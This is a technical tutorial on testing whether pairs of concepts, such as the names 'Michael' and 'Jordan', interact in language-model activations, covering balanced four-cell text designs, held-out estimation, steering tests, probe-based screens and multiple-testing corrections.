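More than one explanation can be true. Robertson and colleagues' data come closest to testing for an interaction, because they include activations with and without a behaviour for the same question. But the questions differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the variation to a particular second concept. A more precise test would be to write each question in an anxious and a calm form, collect several answers to each, and check whether anxiety changes the direction for humour in the same way across topics.

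## How to search for interacting concepts in activations

Testing whether anxiety changes the direction for humour requires a four-cell design, which also works for any other two concepts that can occur separately. The procedure is to choose a pair of concepts, write texts for the four cells, estimate the interaction vector $w$ from some of the texts, test it on the rest, and then add or remove $w$ while the model runs to see whether the output changes.

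### Choosing pairs

The first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan" are a good pair to start with. Each occurs in many people's names, but together they usually refer to a basketball player, so it would be useful for a model to represent the combination.

Attention weights can suggest other candidates. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) lists pairs of tokens that attention heads link strongly. For "Jackson", one head's top-ranked partners included "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse". Such a head copies more information about "Michael" to "Jackson" than to most other surnames. This is an interaction, but $w$ might only strengthen the existing direction for "Michael" instead of adding a new one.

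Some famous names are less suitable. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports that, in GPT-2 Small, minimizing the probability of "basketball" for Kobe Bryant required suppressing a direction at both "Kobe" and "Bryant". According to the paper, this is because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball. With a pair like this, the sum of the two names' separate contributions may be enough to produce the right answer.

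A correct answer about Michael Jordan doesn't prove an interaction either. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits one attention head's effect on the next token after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" between parts of the prompt. The name contributed 0.397 to "basketball" and the words about playing a sport contributed 1.026. The head's total effect on "basketball" was 1.427, almost exactly the sum of the two. With the contribution from the sport words alone, "games" ranked first, so adding the name's contribution changed the top answer without any interaction in that head.

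The control should be an arbitrary pair with the same grammar, such as "Dennis" and "Palmer". Any first name and surname form a full name, which alone might produce some interaction. One control pair isn't enough, because Marks could read XORs of unrelated concepts. A few hundred arbitrary pairs would show whether the interaction for Michael Jordan is unusually large.

### Building four balanced cells

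The easiest way to balance the cells is to write the texts in blocks of four that differ only in the names:

| | Other surname | "Jordan" |
|---|---|---|
| Other first name | I was reading about Daniel Foster. | I was reading about Daniel Jordan. |
| "Michael" | I was reading about Michael Foster. | I was reading about Michael Jordan. |

Each block uses a new sentence and new substitute names. The substitutes should have the same number of tokens as the originals, and no combination should be a famous name such as "Michael Jackson".

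With 400 blocks, 200 can be used to estimate $w$ and 200 to test it. Blocks that share a sentence or a substitute name should stay in the same half, so that the test uses new material. Vicidomini similarly kept the true and false versions of each fact together when dividing the data.

Results also depend on which token's activation is recorded. Vicidomini used true and false sentences that differed in their final word, such as "star" and "planet", and therefore added a full stop and recorded the activation there. Without the full stop, a full linear probe's average AUROC advantage over a single truth direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the measurement reflected the words themselves.

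The four-cell design partly protects against this problem. At the surname, the embedding layer contains only the surname's own vector, which cancels out of $w$ in every block, so any nonzero $w$ there means the cells don't match. In later layers, $w$ is worth checking at both the surname, where the model can first combine the names, and the full stop, where all four texts have the same token.

### Testing the vector on new texts

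Each estimation block gives one interaction contrast, and the estimate $\hat w$ is the average of these contrasts. Dividing $\hat w$ by its length gives a direction, and the inner product of each held-out activation with this direction gives one number per activation.

Here is an invented result for 200 held-out prompts per cell, with a standard deviation of 2 within each cell:

| Cell | Mean for "Michael" and "Jordan" | Mean for "Dennis" and "Palmer" |
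|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| First name only | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Surname only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The contrast for "Michael" and "Jordan", and its standard error, are

$$3.1-0.0-0.2+0.1=3.0,\qquad \sqrt{4\times\frac{2^2}{200}}\approx0.28.$$

The 95 percent confidence interval is about 2.4 to 3.6, so the interaction is clearly nonzero. For "Dennis" and "Palmer" the contrast is 0.2, with an interval of about −0.4 to 0.8.

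The individual means help distinguish between directions with the same contrast. For "Michael" and "Jordan", three means are close to zero and only the fourth is far from it, as expected from a direction for AND. Means of 1.5, 0, 0 and 1.5 would also give a contrast of 3.0, but that direction would distinguish texts with both names or neither from texts with exactly one.

A clear difference in means doesn't make the direction a reliable detector. If the means differ by 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a text with both names scores higher than a text with neither only about 86 percent of the time.

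The standard error formula treats all 800 texts as independent. If half of the variance comes from the sentence that the four texts in a block share, that half cancels in the contrast and the standard error falls to 0.20. If the 200 blocks reuse only 20 sentences, the true error may be larger than the formula gives. It is safer to average the contrasts for each sentence and calculate the error from how much these averages vary.

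### Why the raw length of w misleads

It is tempting to skip the held-out test and simply report the length of $\hat w$. But noise adds to the length in every dimension. Suppose the true $w$ is zero and activations have 4,096 dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 1. With 200 prompts per cell, the typical length of $\hat w$ is

$$\sqrt{4096\times\frac{4}{200}}\approx9.$$

Projecting the same texts onto $\hat w$ doesn't help, because the contrast is then the length of $\hat w$. With a standard error of 0.14, the contrast would appear to be 64 standard errors from zero even though the names don't interact.

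Dividing the texts into two halves and estimating $w$ from each fixes this. The noise in the two estimates is independent, so it doesn't add to their inner product on average, and the expected inner product is the squared length of the true $w$. This table uses the same noise and two halves of 100 prompts per cell.

| True length of $w$ | Typical length of $\hat w$ from all prompts | Expected inner product of halves | Approximate cosine of halves |
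|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 9 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 100 | 0.38 |

By chance alone, the cosine would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even 0.05 is some evidence of an interaction. The raw lengths in the first two rows are almost the same.

Noise also makes the held-out contrast too small. When the true $w$ has length 3, $\hat w$ has a cosine of only about 0.31 with it, so the expected contrast is about 0.9 instead of 3. So a small contrast for "Dennis" and "Palmer" doesn't show that their interaction is equally small in every direction.

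Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, so chance cosines can vary more than this example suggests. One can measure how much they vary by randomly reversing the signs of the block contrasts and repeating the whole calculation a few hundred times. This works because reversing the signs makes no systematic difference if there is no interaction and the noise is symmetric.

Each repeat of the calculation with shuffled labels should include any choice of layer. Vicidomini did this for the truth direction, randomly swapping the true and false labels within pairs in 200 runs. The best of 29 layers had an average AUROC of 0.588 across these runs, well above the chance level of 0.5, and reached 0.664 or more in 5 percent of them. With the real labels, the AUROC was 0.938, higher than in any shuffled run.

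Estimating an interaction vector usually takes far more data than estimating an ordinary concept vector. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, two independent difference-in-means vectors from 128 stories per side had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. The interaction vector $w$ combines four means instead of two, which doubles the noise variance, and it is often shorter than the concept's vector.

In the same study, the researchers presented each story either as a user's message or as the assistant's reply, and the concept vectors for these two formats had an average cosine of 0.955 in Qwen3-8B. If the two vectors are equally long, their difference, which is the interaction between concept and format, is roughly 0.3 times as long as either. With the same scatter, measuring an interaction of this size as reliably as the concept vectors were measured would take about 2,800 stories per cell.

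### Adding and removing w

A reproducible $w$ shows that the activations contain an interaction. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and measuring an output that should depend on the pair. Here, the text could continue with "He plays the sport of", and the output could be the logit of "basketball" minus the average logit of several other sports. A logit difference avoids the interactions that converting logits to probabilities can create.

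1. To remove the interaction, subtract $w$ from the activations for "Michael Jordan". On average, this moves them to where they would be if the two names simply added.
2. To add it, start from "Daniel Jordan". Adding $u$, the effect of "Michael" without "Jordan", gives the activation that simple addition predicts for "Michael Jordan". Adding $u+w$ gives the actual mean. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of $w$.
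3. Repeat both tests with random vectors of the same length and with interaction vectors from arbitrary pairs, rescaled to that length.

Adding $w$ to "Daniel Foster" is a weaker test because it creates an activation with the interaction but neither of its parts. No text produces this combination, so an odd output would be hard to interpret.

This test makes sense only if the estimate is accurate. In the example with a true length of 3, most of $\hat w$ is noise, so adding it would mainly push the activation in a random direction. Random vectors can also change the output noticeably, as they did in Scherbakov and colleagues' jailbreak test.

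A real effect should depend on which direction is removed. Vicidomini removed the part of several layers' contributions that lay along the truth direction. This made truth readable again in 17 of 18 cases, while removing a random direction changed nothing. The test measured readability rather than the model's answers, but the random-direction control is useful for both.

A negative result at one layer is weak evidence. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B for tasks such as completing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer. But for these sequences, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target word's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The model may also have copied the information to another token, as the Kobe Bryant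 example suggests. The search should therefore cover several layers and tokens, with $w$ estimated separately for each.

### Screening half a million pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 concepts form 536,130 pairs. Testing every pair with 400 texts per cell would take about 858 million texts. At the price they paid for their stories, writing these texts would cost about $207,000, not including the cost of running them through a model. A cheaper screen can select which pairs to test with the full procedure.

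One option is to look for interacting pairs of SAE latents. Koromilas and colleagues' PolySAE has an interaction vector for each pair, so one can rank pairs by the lengths of these vectors without writing new texts. Ma and colleagues' subset experiments measure effects on the output more directly. Across five difficult benchmarks, combinations of latents selected with their pairwise models gave the correct answer a higher probability than combinations selected with first-order models. However, these experiments need hundreds of runs per prompt and cover only a few latents at a time.

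The ranking also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trains crosscoders, a relative of SAEs, with a penalty on interactions. With the penalty, keeping only the most important feature preserved more of the model's performance. The trade-off between this concentration of performance in one feature and reconstruction quality was similar for Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. An interaction that one dictionary spreads over several latents may therefore look different in another.

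### Cross-derivatives

A *cross-derivative* measures how the effect of adding one concept direction changes as one adds a little of another. For an output $f$ and the directions $v_A$ and $v_B$, it equals

$$v_A^\top H v_B,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the activation. Software can calculate $Hv_A$ without computing all of $H$, and the inner products with the other 1,035 directions then give every cross-derivative involving A. For each prompt, 1,036 calculations of this kind cover all 536,130 pairs.

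*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) traces the idea to a 2003 paper on statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes and a 2006 paper on shallow neural networks. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) adds up the average sizes of a feature's cross-derivatives with all other features. This total could be used to find concepts that interact a lot before examining individual pairs.

Cross-derivatives can miss an interaction created by a sharp threshold. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes AND, but its output is constant below the threshold and linear above it, so its cross-derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Comparing the outputs with $a$ and $b$ each set to 0 or 1 gives the correct interaction of 1, so it is better to check promising pairs with full-sized steps.

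*Explaining Explanations* (2020) instead averages second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. This can find curvature between the two points if the function is smooth, but not if it uses exact ReLUs, because their second derivative is zero almost everywhere on the path.

The effect of a small change can also be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares gradient predictions with the actual effects of removing SAE latents. On some prompts, the predictions were accurate for single latents but not for a set of latents removed together.

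Even an accurate cross-derivative measures how later layers respond to two directions, so it can be large when $w$ is zero at the layer being studied. It is therefore most useful for suggesting pairs that may have a conjunctive direction later in the model.

### Quadratic probes

A *quadratic probe* adds products of activation coordinates to a linear probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use the form

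$$s=c+q\cdot x+\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\,(p_r\cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the activation and training sets the other quantities. With 4,096 coordinates there are about 8.4 million different products, but with $R=64$ the quadratic part has only about 262,000 parameters.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the linear part first and then kept it fixed, so the quadratic part could only improve on what the linear probe had learned. They added terms up to the fifth order in the same way. The task was to recognise harmful prompts, with 86,800 labelled examples for training and validation and 1,700 for testing. The table gives F1 scores for the linear probe and the full polynomial.

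| Language model | Validation, linear → polynomial | Test, linear → polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 → 98.34 | 88.03 → 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 → 97.62 | 85.53 → 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.37 → 98.13 | 86.70 → 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 → 97.18 | 83.24 → 84.48 |

The gains on the test set are small. In Qwen, the polynomial improved the validation score by 1.85 points but the test score by only 0.04, so most of what the extra terms learned didn't carry over to the test prompts. A simpler probe that used only pairwise products scored within one point of the polynomial on every test. Oldfield and colleagues expect smaller datasets to need stronger measures against overfitting.

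A quadratic probe can read XOR even when A and B only add ($w = 0$), because it can multiply their readings, which a linear probe can't do. So if only the quadratic probe can read XOR, the model probably has no strong conjunctive direction, since that would make XOR linearly readable.

A better screen would train the probe to predict the language model's output from the readings for the 1,036 concepts. A large weight on the product of two readings would suggest that later layers combine those concepts. Products of raw coordinates are much harder to interpret. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the quadratic probe gave a score of 18.11, but the leading pairs of coordinates contributed only 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues suggest using SAE latents instead of raw coordinates.

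### The gap between nonlinear and linear probes

One could also look for concepts that a nonlinear probe reads much better than a linear one. Billa measured a gap of this kind in five groups of prompts. The linear side was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier activation and checks whether the correct token comes first. The nonlinear side passed the activation through a small trained network before doing the same. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with each method at its best layer:

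| Prompts | Model's own accuracy | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% | 24.3 points |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% | 21.8 points |
| Word changes | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% | 13.5 points |
| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% | 17.7 points |
| Geography | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100% | 72.0 points |

Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but the logit lens isn't a trained linear probe. It can fail because the concept's direction differs from the answer token's direction in the output layer. Billa's trained linear probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, though they had the easier task of separating two groups of prompts. Much of the gap may therefore not be due to nonlinearity.

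The nonlinear probe may also have learned part of the task itself. It answered every geography prompt correctly, while the language model answered only 60.1 percent correctly.

Billa also tested 24 pairs of opposing concepts, such as Europe and Asia, in five models. The logit lens score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, so it is useful for choosing which concepts to steer and at which layer. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes can screen for nonlinear encoding if both are trained on the same labels and examples, but a gap in their performance wouldn't show which two concepts interact.

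| Screen | What a high score suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of SAE latents | The decoder or the output depends on the combination | Results depend on the dictionary |
| Cross-derivatives | Later layers respond to one concept differently when the other is present | Can miss sharp thresholds |
| Quadratic probes | Products of readings help to predict a label or output | Can succeed when $w$ is zero |
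| Nonlinear minus linear probe | A linear probe misses some of the information | Doesn't identify a pair |

Cross-derivatives and SAE latents are the most useful starting points because they yield specific candidate pairs. The full test should also include a random sample of the pairs the screen rejected, since this is the only way to estimate how many interactions the screen misses.

### Correcting for many tests

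If none of the 536,130 pairs interacted, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 26,800 false positives. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent. A pair then passes only if its p-value is below about $9\times10^{-8}$, which means its contrast must be at least about 5.3 standard errors from zero. The invented contrast for "Michael" and "Jordan" passes because it is more than 10 standard errors from zero.

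This correction can miss many weaker interactions. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs it selects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ where the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/536{,}130$. All pairs up to that position pass. If 1,000 pairs pass, about 50 may be false positives.

A screen reduces the number of tests to correct for. With a shortlist of 500 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.9 standard errors. This threshold is valid only if the full test uses new texts, because a pair may have passed the screen partly due to chance patterns in the original texts. Each layer and token tested also counts as a separate test, unless the sign-reversal calculation already accounts for the choice of layer and token.

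The tests aren't independent, since every concept belongs to 1,035 pairs. A flaw in the texts for one concept can produce hundreds of false positives. With enough data, almost every pair will also show some nonzero interaction, so it is more useful to report the size of $w$ relative to $u$ and $v$ and compare it with the sizes for arbitrary pairs.

### What can go wrong

Unbalanced cells can create an interaction unrelated to the pair. If texts about Michael Jordan mention sport more often than the texts in the other cells, $\hat w$ will include part of the direction for sport, even if the representations of the two names simply add. One sign of this is an interaction at tokens before the surname, where the activations can't yet depend on the surname.

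Other words in a text can also reveal that both names are present. If another language model writes the texts, it may use words such as "legend" only in that case. A classifier given only word counts, with the names left out, should not be able to distinguish texts with both names from the others. A stable vector doesn't rule out this problem. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, vectors became reproducible faster when the two sides of a contrast differed more in vocabulary, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65.

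Overfitting produces a large contrast on the texts used to estimate $w$ and a much smaller one on new texts. The new texts may need to differ substantially from the original ones to reveal this drop, because sentences built from the same template can share the same accidental patterns.

Interventions can push activations outside their normal range. In the worked example, adding 3 along the interaction direction to "Daniel Jordan" activations gives an average of 3.2, close to the usual 3.1 for "Michael Jordan". Adding 15 gives an average about six standard deviations above that usual value. Typical signs that activations have left their normal range are repetitive text, changed answers to unrelated questions, and similar effects from random vectors. Billa's steered answers became repetitive at high steering strengths.

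Scherbakov and colleagues made strengths comparable by setting them to 10, 25 or 50 percent of the average activation length at each layer. But an activation of normal length can still be abnormal, so the direction needs checking too.

### From results to conclusions

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| $w$ is nonzero at the embedding layer or before the second name | The cells don't match, and the texts need fixing |
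| $\hat w$ is long, but estimates from separate halves don't agree | The length could be noise, so there is no evidence of an interaction |
| Separate halves give an inner product near zero, with a narrow confidence interval | Any interaction at this layer and token is small |
| The held-out contrast is clear but no larger than for arbitrary pairs | The concepts interact, but nothing suggests a special representation of this pair |
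| The held-out contrast is unusually large, but changing $w$ has no effect | The activations contain an interaction, but there is no evidence that the model uses it there |
| Changing $w$ affects the output, but control vectors have the same effect | The output is sensitive to disturbances in general |
| Removing $w$ has a specific effect, but adding it does not | The model uses $w$ in this context, but may need other information as well |
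| Adding and removing $w$ have opposite effects, both larger than with control vectors | The model uses the interaction for this output |
| That result holds, and only the mean for both concepts stands out along $w$ | The model uses a direction that behaves like AND for this output |
| The concepts interact in the output, but $w$ is small | Later layers or other tokens probably combine the concepts |
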